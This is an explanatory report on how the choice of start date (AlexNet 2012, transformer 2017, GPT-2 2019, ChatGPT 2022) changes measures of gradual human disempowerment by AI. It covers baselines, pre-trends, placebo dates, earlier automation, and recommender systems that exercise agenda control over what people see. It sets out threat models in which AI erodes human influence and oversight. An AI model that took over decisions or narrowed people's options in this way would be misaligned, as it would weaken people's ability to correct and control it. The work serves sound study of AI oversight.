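# 2012, 2017, 2019 or November 2022: AI milestones as start dates for measuring human disempowerment

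## How a start date changes a measure of human influence

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and states through many small handovers to artificial intelligence, without any AI system seizing power. Influence here means how much people's choices and participation shape what economies, cultures and states do. Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term in their January 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Position*, the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML later that year, contrasts it with the abrupt takeovers that most writing on AI risk had described.

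Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons large social systems serve people at all. People have some explicit controls, such as voting or taking their money elsewhere. The systems also depend on people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and officials, and a culture needs people to make things and pass them on, so each has to keep those people more or less content. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, this dependence weakens. So do the explicit controls, because strikes and boycotts are less effective when the people behind them are no longer needed. Losses in one system also spread to the others. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first in that chain, arguing that people draw from it the values with which they govern the economy and the state. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become permanent, which they would consider an existential catastrophe.

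*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that hypotheses of this type assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progress will continue without interruption. This objection applies to forecasts, but measuring how much influence people have lost so far requires only a point of comparison in the past and no assumption about future progress.

Measuring a change in human influence requires an indicator, an anchor date and a baseline. The indicator is a measurable series that stands in for human influence, such as the share of new text that people write. The anchor date is the date from which the change is counted. The baseline is the level of the indicator at or before that date, which the measurer treats as normal. Four AI milestones are natural candidates for the anchor date: the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, the transformer architecture in 2017, the language model GPT-2 in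 2019 and the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Indicators without a first year

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each of the three systems. For the economy, in addition to labour's share of national income, they suggest measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between industries that run on AI and those that run on people. For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI, the number and depth of relationships between people and AI systems, and changes in how culture passes from person to person. For politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation (a stand-in for whether people can still understand it), AI's role in courts, policy-making and propaganda, and the power of democratic mechanisms to change outcomes.

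Kulveit and colleagues also warn that external reference points are lacking. An engineer can check a single AI system against the wishes of people outside it, but nobody stands outside a whole society. If AI has already affected what people read, want and vote for, their present contentment is a poor guide to what they have lost. A fixed date in the past seems to replace the missing reference point, but somebody has to choose the date, and Kulveit and colleagues don't propose one.

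The later proposals don't set a start date either. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the research organisation RAND, start from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. They would track decisive coalitions, which are sets of participants whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. They would measure how these coalitions are spread across a decision process, how many members the smallest one needs, and how many of those members are human. They note that no widely accepted metrics exist yet, and they recommend monitoring over time but don't recommend a starting year. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux emphasises trends in how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. *AI Researchers Must Help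 Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls first for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, which time-series methods might then detect early.

The most exact definition covers a single person who takes advice from a single AI system. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines an index of the form

Dis(t) = V_alone − E[V(t)]

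V_alone is the value the person could have secured at the outset without AI, judged by their original preferences. E[V(t)] is the expected value, by the same preferences, of how they carry on at time t, after the advice has changed their circumstances and their reliance on it. In the model, reliance grows with use and fades with disuse. For example, someone who asks for driving directions and finds them good might stop checking them, and a year later be unable to work out the route alone.

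This index is anchored to a condition (the person before any advice) rather than a calendar year, so two people who took up chatbots three years apart have baselines three years apart. Oberman also concedes a difficulty that every fixed anchor shares. The index will always compare people with their unassisted former selves, even as their actual unassisted skill decays.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring disempowerment in ordinary use of AI. The researchers classified 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude by their potential to lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe potential for each of these appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. To measure the trend, the researchers used a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions that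 users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps those for longer. The rate of moderate or severe potential rose between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, but the researchers could not determine why. The stored data begin about two years after ChatGPT's release, so the baseline comes from a time when people were already using chatbots. People who rate conversations may also differ from people who do not.

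Related work does use start years. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, compares national indicators bearing on AI sovereignty from a common baseline of 2013, without claiming that anything happened that year. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) sets AI capability at 1.00 for GPT-3 in 2020 and puts it at about 1.90 for 2026. In Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a collection of public forecasts about work in the United States, forecasters predict changes relative to 2025. These series measure national resources, machine capability and jobs, not human influence. Even *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard designed with gradual disempowerment in mind, introduces its indicators without a reference year.

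None of these published measures of disempowerment depends on a chosen calendar year. The four candidate dates come from the history of machine learning and from empirical studies that needed a date for AI's arrival. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of how schooling and experience affect pay, is typical. It dates AI's arrival to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public and large language models became widely known.

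### Research results, a demonstration and mass adoption

The four dates mark different kinds of events. AlexNet (2012) and the transformer (2017) were research results that specialists noticed but almost nobody else encountered in the year they appeared. OpenAI showed GPT-2 to the public in February 2019 by publishing samples of its writing, but held back the full model until that November. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought mass adoption because anyone with a browser could use it.

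The start date matters because each option implies a view of AI exposure, the contact between AI and a social system that a measure counts as a possible cause of change. A measure that starts at a research result covers everything later built on that result, but it also covers several years with little contact and plenty of other change. Starting at mass adoption puts the date close to the contact itself, but it means counting every earlier use of machine learning as part of normal life, including the systems that had already been choosing people's news and videos for years.

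There is no natural earliest start date either. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, written by a co-author of the original paper, says the process could be seen already at work in advertising, corporate media and money in politics, which makes it "a bit unclear how far back to go". On that view, even a 2012 start date would miss the beginning of the process.

### An invented example

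The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an auditor records the share of small-loan approvals made by people. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes a similar indicator for software operations, the fraction of actions that AI tools initiate, paired with the rate at which people override them. At year-end, the human share of loan approvals is 90% in 2012, 80% in 2017, 76% in 2019, 70% in 2022 and 56% in 2026.

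The relative loss is the fall since the anchor date divided by the baseline. It is 38% from 2012 (34 points out of 90) and 20% from 2022 (14 points out of 70). Suppose also that a regulator has set an alarm to sound once people have lost a quarter of their share. The last column of the table assumes that the share fell evenly between the end of 2022 and the end of 2026.

| Anchor (end of year) | Baseline | Relative loss by end of 2026 | Average loss per year | Alarm at 25% |
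|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 90% | 38% | 2.4 points | September 2023 |
| 2017 | 80% | 30% | 2.7 points | November 2025 |
| 2019 | 76% | 26% | 2.9 points | September 2026 |
| 2022 | 70% | 20% | 3.5 points | silent; end of 2027 at the same pace |

Every row describes the same loans and ends at the same 56%, but the alarm goes off for only three of the four start dates. Choosing the earliest start date rather than the latest changes whether a regulator would have acted during a period of more than four years. Someone could also start in 2012 to make the loss look large, or in 2022 to make it look fast, without misreporting anything.

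The start date makes a bigger difference if the indicator measures the machine share instead of the human share. The machine share rises from 10% to 44% if the count starts in 2012, an increase of 340%, and from 30% to 44% if it starts in 2022, an increase of 47%.

One way to avoid depending on the start date is to set a floor for the human share instead of measuring its relative loss. An alarm that sounds when the share falls below 60% would sound in November 2025 whichever start date is used. Moon and Boudreaux recommend a similar rule for high-stakes fields, a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. However, a floor needs its own justification, and it doesn't measure how much has changed because of AI.

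The same arithmetic appears in real data on mathematics learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) estimates how fast students' time on problems fell after generative AI arrived, and repeats the estimate with four starting quarters, from the end of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023. The direction is the same for every start, but for college students' learning time the quarterly coefficient goes from −0.0284 with the earliest start to −0.0370 with the latest, about 30% steeper. The study notes that part of this steepening is mechanical, because a straight line fitted to a decline that speeds up will be steeper the later it starts. These starting quarters span less than a year, whereas the start dates compared in this report span ten years.

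### Contaminated baselines, pre-trends and placebo dates

A baseline is contaminated when it already includes some of the effect being measured. In the invented example, the 2022 baseline is 70%, down from an earlier 90%. If machine learning caused part of that fall, a measure that starts in 2022 leaves that part out and so understates AI's effect.

For labour economists, a difference of a few months in the start date can matter. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since extended with data for 2026, compares the first two quarters of 2026 with the same quarters of 2023 in its main three-year estimate. ChatGPT was already a few months old in early 2023, so the estimate depends on the assumption that jobs had not yet responded to it. A second comparison starts in 2022 and relaxes that assumption.

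For culture, the contamination could go back much further. *Memetic Capture* argues that recommendation algorithms on social media, using only primitive AI, had already radicalised political talk, shifted elections and worn down trust in institutions. The paper supports this large claim with a single reference from 2014, which is too little to settle it. But if even a modest version is true, a cultural baseline from 2019 or 2022 describes a public that algorithms had already been influencing for years.

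Moving the anchor date back reduces contamination but raises the problem of pre-trends, which are changes already under way before the anchor date. The invented human share fell by exactly 2 points a year from 2012 to 2022. At that pace, it would have reached 62% at the end of 2026, but it reached 56%. So 8 of the 14 points lost after ChatGPT continue the old trend, and only 6 are new. An analyst who ignores the pre-trend credits ChatGPT with all 14 points, more than twice its share of the decline. Whether AI also caused the other 8 points depends on what drove the older decline, which cannot be determined from the series alone.

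Real baselines are rarely so steady. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) uses October 2019 to November 2022 as its "before" period. A check using only this pre-ChatGPT data found drift between the earlier and later parts of the period. COVID-19 is the likely cause, since the earliest part includes both the slump and the rebound. Any baseline that covers 2020 carries this risk, and the pandemic years come immediately before any start date at the end of 2022. Starting the baseline in July 2021 avoids the worst of the pandemic but reduces the reference data from 36,062 observations to 16,133.

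A placebo date is a false start date. The analyst runs the same calculation as if AI had arrived then, and expects to find no effect. If an effect appears, either the method produces effects at any date or something else was already changing. In the invented series, a plain before-and-after comparison would show a loss at any date, including 2015, so it would fail this test.

*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) applies the test to its estimate of how Google's AI-written search summaries affected activity on the discussion site Reddit. It compares communities that are safe for work with communities that are not. It tries three false dates from before the summaries: a licensing deal between Reddit and Google, an update to Google's search in March 2024, and Reddit's stock-market listing. The number of comments per day passed the test at all three dates. The number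 of people commenting failed at the listing date, because it was already falling in work-safe communities relative to the others. The study found that the summaries raised activity in work-safe communities, and it treats the earlier decline as a sign that the true effect is larger than its estimate, which follows only if the decline would have continued without the summaries.

Analysts can also choose a start date by using a statistical procedure to look for a structural break, a point where the behaviour of a series changes. The invented series has one at the end of 2022, where the yearly loss rises from 2 points to 3.5, although five observations would be far too few for any procedure to establish it. Evidence of a break shows when a series changed, but its cause needs separate evidence, since much besides ChatGPT was changing in late 2022.

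### Adoption and loss of influence

All of this assumes that a falling human share is a loss. A serious objection is that people hand over tasks all the time and are often better off for it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed metrics do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones; if everyone has AI write their code, for example, they may simply be getting more done. Boudreaux, who built RAND's model of eroding agency, told RAND that his own agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations that he couldn't before.

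Economists' measures of exposure to AI are designed not to distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them. Occupational exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could affect. The related index in *Practice Makes Perfect* scores how far the abilities an occupation needs overlap with what AI can do. Under either measure, a highly exposed lawyer might lose her job or take on twice as many cases.

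Sharma and colleagues would separate the two cases by looking at the person's beliefs, values and actions. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining satellite navigation is a loss of skill, and they do not count it, or deference in itself, as disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar standard to whole societies, looking at whether people keep the practical means to change goals, challenge decisions and take authority back. On this account, disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way of restoring it.

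By that standard, the auditor's 34-point fall might be harmless. If the bank's staff set the lending rules, can see when the system goes wrong and can switch it off, they may have more control over lending than they had in 2012, when they spent their days signing forms. The indicator can also miss a real loss of influence. Moon and Boudreaux describe agenda control, where AI selects which options reach the people who choose. The human share of decisions could then stay at 90% for fourteen years while people's actual influence declined.

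Moving the start date changes the size of the fall but doesn't show whether the fall is a loss of control. Any start date therefore needs a companion measure of control, taken both before and after it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending human overseers cases they ought to reject and checking whether they approve them anyway. A low override rate could reflect either good advice or inattention, and planted errors would help tell them apart. But auditors have to run this test at the time. Counts of who signed which loan may survive from 2012, but nobody can now test whether that year's loan officers would have approved a bad application. For the older start dates, the data most likely to exist are therefore the least informative about influence.

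## Automation already in place before 2012

By 2012, companies and governments were routinely using welding robots, credit scores, trading programs, search rankings and software that worked out benefit claims. Few people would call most of these systems AI today, but each took a decision, or some bargaining power, away from the people who had held it. A measure that starts at any of the four dates therefore includes these effects in its baseline.

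### Robots and routine work

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated how industrial robots changed employment and wages in the United States between 1990 and 2007. It counted only machines that run without an operator and can be reprogrammed for different tasks, such as welding, painting and packaging. This excludes single-purpose machines such as looms. Between 1993 and 2007, American industry added about one robot for every thousand workers.

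Comparing towns that have many robots with towns that have few could mislead, because car-making towns might have been declining anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead calculated how exposed each of 722 local labour markets was to robots. In simplified form:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × growth of robots in that industry in Europe)

The job shares come from before the recent advances in robotics, and the robot figures come from European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting robots. A town with many car workers therefore gets a high score regardless of how many robots its own factories bought. Using European figures also filters out purely American causes, such as an industry turning to robots because its labour relations had worsened.

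*Robots and Jobs* estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the local population in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and local wages by 0.77%, compared with an area that had no exposure to robots. The national estimates are smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42%, because cheaper goods benefit people elsewhere. They are also less certain than the local ones, because they depend on a model of how local economies trade with each other. The 2017 working-paper version gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment and 0.25% to 0.5% for wages.

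Acemoglu and Restrepo use 1990 as their start date, and found that exposure to robots had no relation to local trends in employment or wages from 1970 to 1990. Their main estimate stops at 2007 to exclude the Great Recession, but they also found negative effects up to 2014. For factory work, there is good evidence of an effect that began about twenty years before AlexNet.

Managers could stop or reprogram a robot whenever they liked, and robots made no decisions about what a factory produced or whom it hired. But workers' bargaining position weakened, since a welder's threat to strike is less effective once a machine can weld. Acemoglu and Restrepo did not measure influence, so employment and wages are only proxies for this loss.

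By 2012 the share of people in work would already have fallen in the most exposed areas. The unemployment rate would have reflected only about a quarter of the change, because roughly three-quarters of the additional people without jobs had left the labour force. Labour's share of national income is harder to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as stable at around 60% in the United States for over a century, but Acemoglu and Restrepo found that it fell in industries that adopted more robots, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' series for the business sector fell by several points between 2000 and 2012. Economists disagree about how much of that fall automation explains.

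Computers similarly automated office work that people could write down as rules, such as bookkeeping and filing. Employers chose the software and supervisors could correct its output, but the clerks usually had little say. The share of workers in routine occupations was falling long before 2012, so a measure of occupational exposure that starts that year covers a workforce that had already lost many of its clerks.

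The automation technologies in use before 2012 had different effects, so it would be a mistake to average them into a single pre-trend line. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for robots barely changed when they accounted for Chinese imports and the number of routine jobs in each area. They found no negative effects on jobs or wages from other kinds of information technology, or from investment in machinery generally.

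### Credit scores, rankings and benefit rules

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan, based on their borrowing record. The American company Fair Isaac introduced a general-purpose score in 1989, and mortgage lenders adopted it widely in the mid-1990s. It replaced much of the judgement that loan officers had made after meeting applicants. Lenders still chose the cut-off score, and officers could often override the result within limits set by the bank. Applicants could dispute errors in their records and had a right to know the main reasons for a refusal, but they had less chance of persuading a loan officer in person.

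The matching indicator is the share of applications that a person decides, as in the invented loan example. For real credit cards, that share was probably far below the example's 90% by 2012, so an auditor who started measuring then would have included most of the shift to automated decisions in the baseline.

Search engines and recommendation systems automated the choice of what people see first. From 1998, Google ranked web pages largely by the links from other pages, giving more weight to links from highly ranked pages. Amazon recommended products based on what other customers had bought. Users could ignore the suggestions, and the companies' engineers could change the formulas at any time, but a website owner whose site fell in the rankings could appeal only to the company.

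In April 2012, a few months before AlexNet, Netflix reported that 75% of what its subscribers watched came from some sort of recommendation, which it defined broadly enough to include most of the home screen. Even so, an indicator of how much viewing people find for themselves would have been low before deep learning reached these systems, while an indicator of who makes the final choice would have shown no change, since subscribers still picked what to watch. Selecting the options that subscribers see is a mild form of the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe.

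Governments had been automating decisions too. By about 2000, computers in the Netherlands handled most student grants and ordinary traffic fines without an official looking at the individual case, and officials dealt only with exceptions and objections. Much of the discretion once held by front-line staff passed to the people who turned the law into software, and their mistakes could spread quickly. In Colorado, programmers wrote hundreds of rules incorrectly into a benefits system launched in 2004, which then made large numbers of wrong decisions about food stamps and medical cover. Claimants could appeal to a person, and the state could correct the code, although both took time. The share of decisions that no official had reviewed would have risen well before 2012. Measuring the share of appeals that succeeded would also give some idea of whether people could still correct the system.

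### The flash crash of May 2010

Automated trading provides the most detailed record of people losing and regaining control of a system. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index suddenly fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of the investigation by the two US regulators that oversee shares and futures.

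At 2:32 p.m., a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The company's program sold at a rate of 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell at very high speed, were probably among the first buyers. They soon began selling too, and then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

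The company had made a sale at least this large within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. The company's staff had decided in advance how much decision-making to leave to the program, and they had very little time to reconsider once it was running.

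The first intervention was automatic as well. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to rise. In the share market, many firms' programs also stopped automatically, and staff had to decide whether to continue. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could cover only some of the shares. Others withdrew completely. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

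People then intervened by slower means. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. level. In June the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. Politicians could have gone further. Paul Kanjorski, who chaired the House subcommittee on capital markets, wanted more done to rein in high-frequency traders' algorithms, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

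Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, analyzed trading records that identified individual accounts. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could get to them. The fund's large sale triggered the crash.

The obvious indicator is the share of trading done by programs, which would have risen a lot by 2012. High-frequency traders alone accounted for over a third of E-mini volume in the steepest few minutes of the 2010 Flash Crash, though a crash is a poor guide to a normal day. Even good records may not yield a usable series, because researchers can lose access to them. Kirilenko and colleagues could not directly estimate what high-frequency trading cost the market's traditional intermediaries, because the futures regulator shut off academic access to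 the data after the team published its first results.

### Continuation or redundancy

Researchers disagree about whether cases like these are early stages of gradual disempowerment or a different process. Some lean towards the first view, including the co-author of the original paper who was unsure how far back to go. Information technology lets large organisations standardise what people do. A call-centre script, for example, leaves the employee very little to decide. The same technology helps organisations predict and influence people, so that money buys more political power, which can then bring in more money. None of this requires advanced software, so on this view credit scoring and search ranking are part of the same process as ChatGPT.

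An objection is that much of this history concerns people losing influence to other people. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that a majority of citizens generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Other political scientists dispute how large the gap is, since rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions. But even if Gilens and Page are right, other humans held the influence that ordinary citizens lacked. Someone who favours continuation could reply that concentrated power is easier to hand to machines, because fewer people have to agree.

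David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another co-author of the paper, puts more weight on whether institutions still need people. Another participant in an online forum bluntly summarised his view as being that things change once humans become redundant. In his own forum comments, Duvenaud writes that AI differs from earlier bureaucracies and corporations because it removes their need to keep some people "happy and healthy enough to actually run them". He adds that this dependence never firmly limited how far such organisations could disempower people, but that it gave the people involved some bargaining power.

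He made the same argument at greater length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. But he also said that people's control over their governments was already very weak, and that gradual disempowerment was already happening in a few small ways. He gave clickbait as an example of a market producing what neither its makers nor its audience really want. He thinks AI will strengthen such forces.

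So Duvenaud accepts much of the continuation view. The main question is whether losing control over decisions matters much while institutions still depend on the people who lose it.

The flash crash supports Duvenaud on this point. Programs briefly controlled prices, but people cancelled the worst trades the same day and changed the rules within weeks. Exchanges had reason to act because they need investors' trust. But the crash also supports the other side, since some of the firms that fell back on manual trading could no longer do the whole job. If human capacity declines while people are still needed, they may be less able to recover by the time they are no longer needed.

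Credit scoring and automated benefits fit continuation better, but applicants had never made these decisions themselves. Loan officers and caseworkers had, and automation moved much of their influence to the managers and programmers who set the rules. A count of decisions made by hand would treat all of that influence as lost to machines, even though a large part of it had moved from junior to senior staff.

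Robots are the hardest case to reconcile with a clear threshold. Workers in the exposed areas became less necessary to their employers and lost jobs and pay, as one would expect from Duvenaud's argument, while the economy as a whole still needed human labour. Workers can therefore become redundant one occupation or one town at a time, and their bargaining power can start to fall long before anyone is fully replaceable. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI may compete with them in nearly all cognitive work. That is a reason to expect a larger effect from AI, but robots had already cost some workers jobs and pay.

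Someone who sees AI as a continuation of earlier automation should either start measuring before 2012 or estimate the older trend and subtract it. The right starting year will vary by system, and might be 1990 for factory work and 1989 for consumer credit. Someone who accepts Duvenaud's argument has less reason to start earlier, but can't treat any of the four milestones as the turning point either, because the economy still depended on human work when each one occurred.

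Duvenaud's argument also suggests an indicator that measures dependence on people. For a state, that could be the share of its revenue that comes from people's work. In 2012, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about four-fifths of US federal revenue, mostly from pay rather than investments. By this indicator, the American state still relied heavily on its workers in 2012, after decades in which machines had been taking over decisions about their loans, benefits and what they saw online.

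## 2012: AlexNet and the spread of deep learning

AlexNet is a neural network that labels photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in image recognition. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. The program then guessed five categories for each photograph in a test set, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong.

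The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, according to the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). In October 2012 AlexNet won with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The Toronto team had trained that version partly on extra photographs, but a version trained only on the contest's own photographs still reached 16.4%.

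### How a deep network learns its own features

Earlier winners used features that experts had designed by hand, such as formulas for summarising the edges in a patch of an image. A fairly simple program then learned which combinations of features went with which category.

AlexNet took the raw colours of an image's pixels as input. It had eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, called weights. The first layer passed 96 small filters over the image and recorded how strongly each part matched each filter. Every later layer detected patterns in the output of the layer before it. The last layer gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

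The weights began as random numbers. During training, the network predicted a photograph's category, and a procedure called backpropagation calculated how much each weight had contributed to the error. The training program then changed all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After about 90 passes through the photographs, which took five or six days on two graphics cards, many of the first-layer filters responded to edges at a particular angle or to blobs of colour, although nobody had programmed them to.

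*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) reprints the original paper with a prologue on why the result surprised people. Most vision researchers had thought that someone who understood the task had to design a vision system carefully. A leading conference had rejected a paper by the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun on the grounds that neural networks gave no insight into how to design such a system. The prologue argues that hand-engineering scales less well than methods that "replace the programmer with a powerful general-purpose learning procedure".

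That replacement is a small handover of influence. The Toronto team chose the data, the goal and the size of the network, but not which features it would detect in photographs.

### Why the result redirected research

The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined, and the vast majority used deep networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts that by 2015 the winning error rate was 3.57%, below the roughly 5% of a trained person. The organisers ended the classification contest after 2017, when the winning error rate was 2.25%.

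Dotan and Milli argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) that the shift to deep learning reinforced itself. Researchers took success at labelling photographs as a sign that deep learning would work on other problems. Companies then built software and chips for it, which made it easier to use. Researchers also increasingly compared methods in settings with plenty of data and computing power, where deep learning does best. These comparisons put methods that can do better with small datasets at a disadvantage.

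This standard of success favours organisations that can afford the data and the computers, so Dotan and Milli think it encourages the centralisation of power.

Dotan and Milli also reproduce an OpenAI chart of the computing power used to train notable AI systems. In the chart, computing power doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. In a larger dataset that Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022, the change comes at around 2010 and the later doubling time is about six months. Even for a measure so closely related to AlexNet, the date of the change depends on which systems the researchers include.

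### From the contest to everyday products

Deep learning reached the public at different times in different products. Google began using a deep network for speech recognition on Android phones in July 2012, three months before AlexNet's contest results. The network came from a separate line of research that also involved Hinton.

| Use | Deep learning in service | Delay after October 2012 |
|---|---|---|
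| Speech recognition on Android phones | July 2012 | none; three months earlier |
| Face recognition on Facebook | early 2015 | a little over two years |
| YouTube recommendations | by September 2016 | less than four years |
| Google Translate | September 2016 | almost four years |

People who dictate a message can read the result and correct it, so they give up very little. Face recognition software, however, can identify people who never asked to use it. Facebook began suggesting names for the faces in users' photographs in 2010, using older methods, and later introduced a deep network, DeepFace. In November 2021 the company announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion people. A measure of disempowerment from 2012 to 2026 would need to record both the introduction of DeepFace and the withdrawal of the system.

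Google Translate used to piece translations together from stored phrases. It then switched to a deep network, though not a transformer, that read whole sentences. The change improved translation quality but didn't give readers much more control, because a reader who knows only one of the two languages can't easily check either kind of translation.

### How YouTube's deep ranking system works

Recommendation is the strongest candidate for a change in human influence, because it affects what people see before they choose. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how Google's engineers rebuilt YouTube's recommendation system around two deep networks. The first narrows millions of videos to a few hundred candidates, and the second ranks them.

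The first network represents each video as a list of numbers, called an embedding. It averages the embeddings of videos the viewer has recently watched, does the same for recent searches, and adds details such as the viewer's age, gender, region and device. Several layers turn all this into a list of numbers for the viewer, u. If v_i is the list for video i, the estimated probability that the viewer watches that video next is

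P(i) = exp(v_i · u) / Σ_j exp(v_j · u)

The sum includes a term for every video in the system's vocabulary, so calculating it for each request would take too long. In live use, the system instead searches for the videos whose numbers best match the viewer's.

YouTube has thumbs-up buttons and surveys that record what viewers say they like, but the engineers trained this network mainly on the videos people finished, because those records are far more plentiful.

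The second network scores the few hundred candidates using hundreds of further details. These include how many videos the viewer has watched from the same channel, and whether YouTube recently showed them this video without success. The score estimates how long the viewer will watch. To produce it, the engineers trained the network to predict clicks but weighted each click by the viewing time that followed. The odds it learns are then approximately

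odds = total viewing time after clicks / number of times viewers did not click

Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times. The first gets 20 clicks and viewers watch for five minutes on average, so its odds are 100 minutes watched divided by 980 showings without a click, or about 0.10. The second has a misleading thumbnail and gets 80 clicks, but viewers leave after half a minute on average, so its odds are 40/920, or about 0.04. The first video ranks higher despite getting a quarter of the clicks. As long as clicks are rare, the odds are close to the average viewing time per showing, which is 0.10 minutes for the first video and 0.04 for the second.

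Engineers still chose viewing time as the system's goal, prepared many of the details by hand, and used live experiments on viewers to decide which version to keep. Viewers could ignore the suggestions or search for something else. But no editor looked at the list before it appeared, and viewers had no practical way to learn what the two networks had left out. This is the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe, on a service with more than a billion users.

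### The case for counting recommenders

A 2012 start date counts all of this as AI exposure, while a start in 2019 or 2022 leaves it in the baseline. The exposure was already large by January 2018, when YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, said that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of the time people spent watching YouTube.

*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo et al., 2025) makes the fullest argument for including recommenders. It defines coevolution as a process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. People's choices become training data, and the trained system influences their next choices, which are then used to train it again. Librarians and advertisers have always influenced what people choose, but Pedreschi and colleagues argue that recommenders are more pervasive and persuasive, learn from a record of nearly every choice, and can be retrained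 with little human oversight.

A simulation of predictive policing that they cite shows how such a loop can go wrong. The program sends officers to the district where it predicts the most crime. The officers find crimes there because that is where they look, and their reports raise the next prediction. Over many rounds, the simulated crime figures drift far from the historical ones. The researchers largely fixed this by giving less weight to crimes that officers found in places where the program had already sent them.

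Pedreschi and colleagues also ask who owns the "means of recommendation", since a few companies run the largest systems and tune them for profit. If viewers have lost influence, some of it may have gone to these companies' managers, as with credit scoring.

There is less evidence from real platforms than there is theory. Pedreschi and colleagues note that the companies own most of the data and seldom release it. Most studies record what users chose but not what the system had just recommended, and outsiders don't know how often a platform retrains its system. One study of YouTube found that recommendations can contribute to political polarisation, but mainly through the user's own preferences.

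The best evidence they cite is an experiment in which Twitter kept one group of users on a feed that showed the newest posts first and gave another group a feed ranked by machine learning. Ranking amplified political messages, and mainstream right-wing parties generally gained more from it than left-wing ones. The experiment measured what people saw but not whether it changed their opinions or votes.

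The Twitter experiment also avoids much of the problem of choosing a start date. Both groups lived through the same elections and owned the same kinds of phone, so the unranked group provides a baseline from the same period. Ranking still affected this group slightly, because its users followed people whose own feeds Twitter ranked. But comparing the two groups isolates the effect of ranking far better than comparing 2012 with 2018, and a platform can set up such an experiment in any year.

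### Job advertisements from 2010 to 2018

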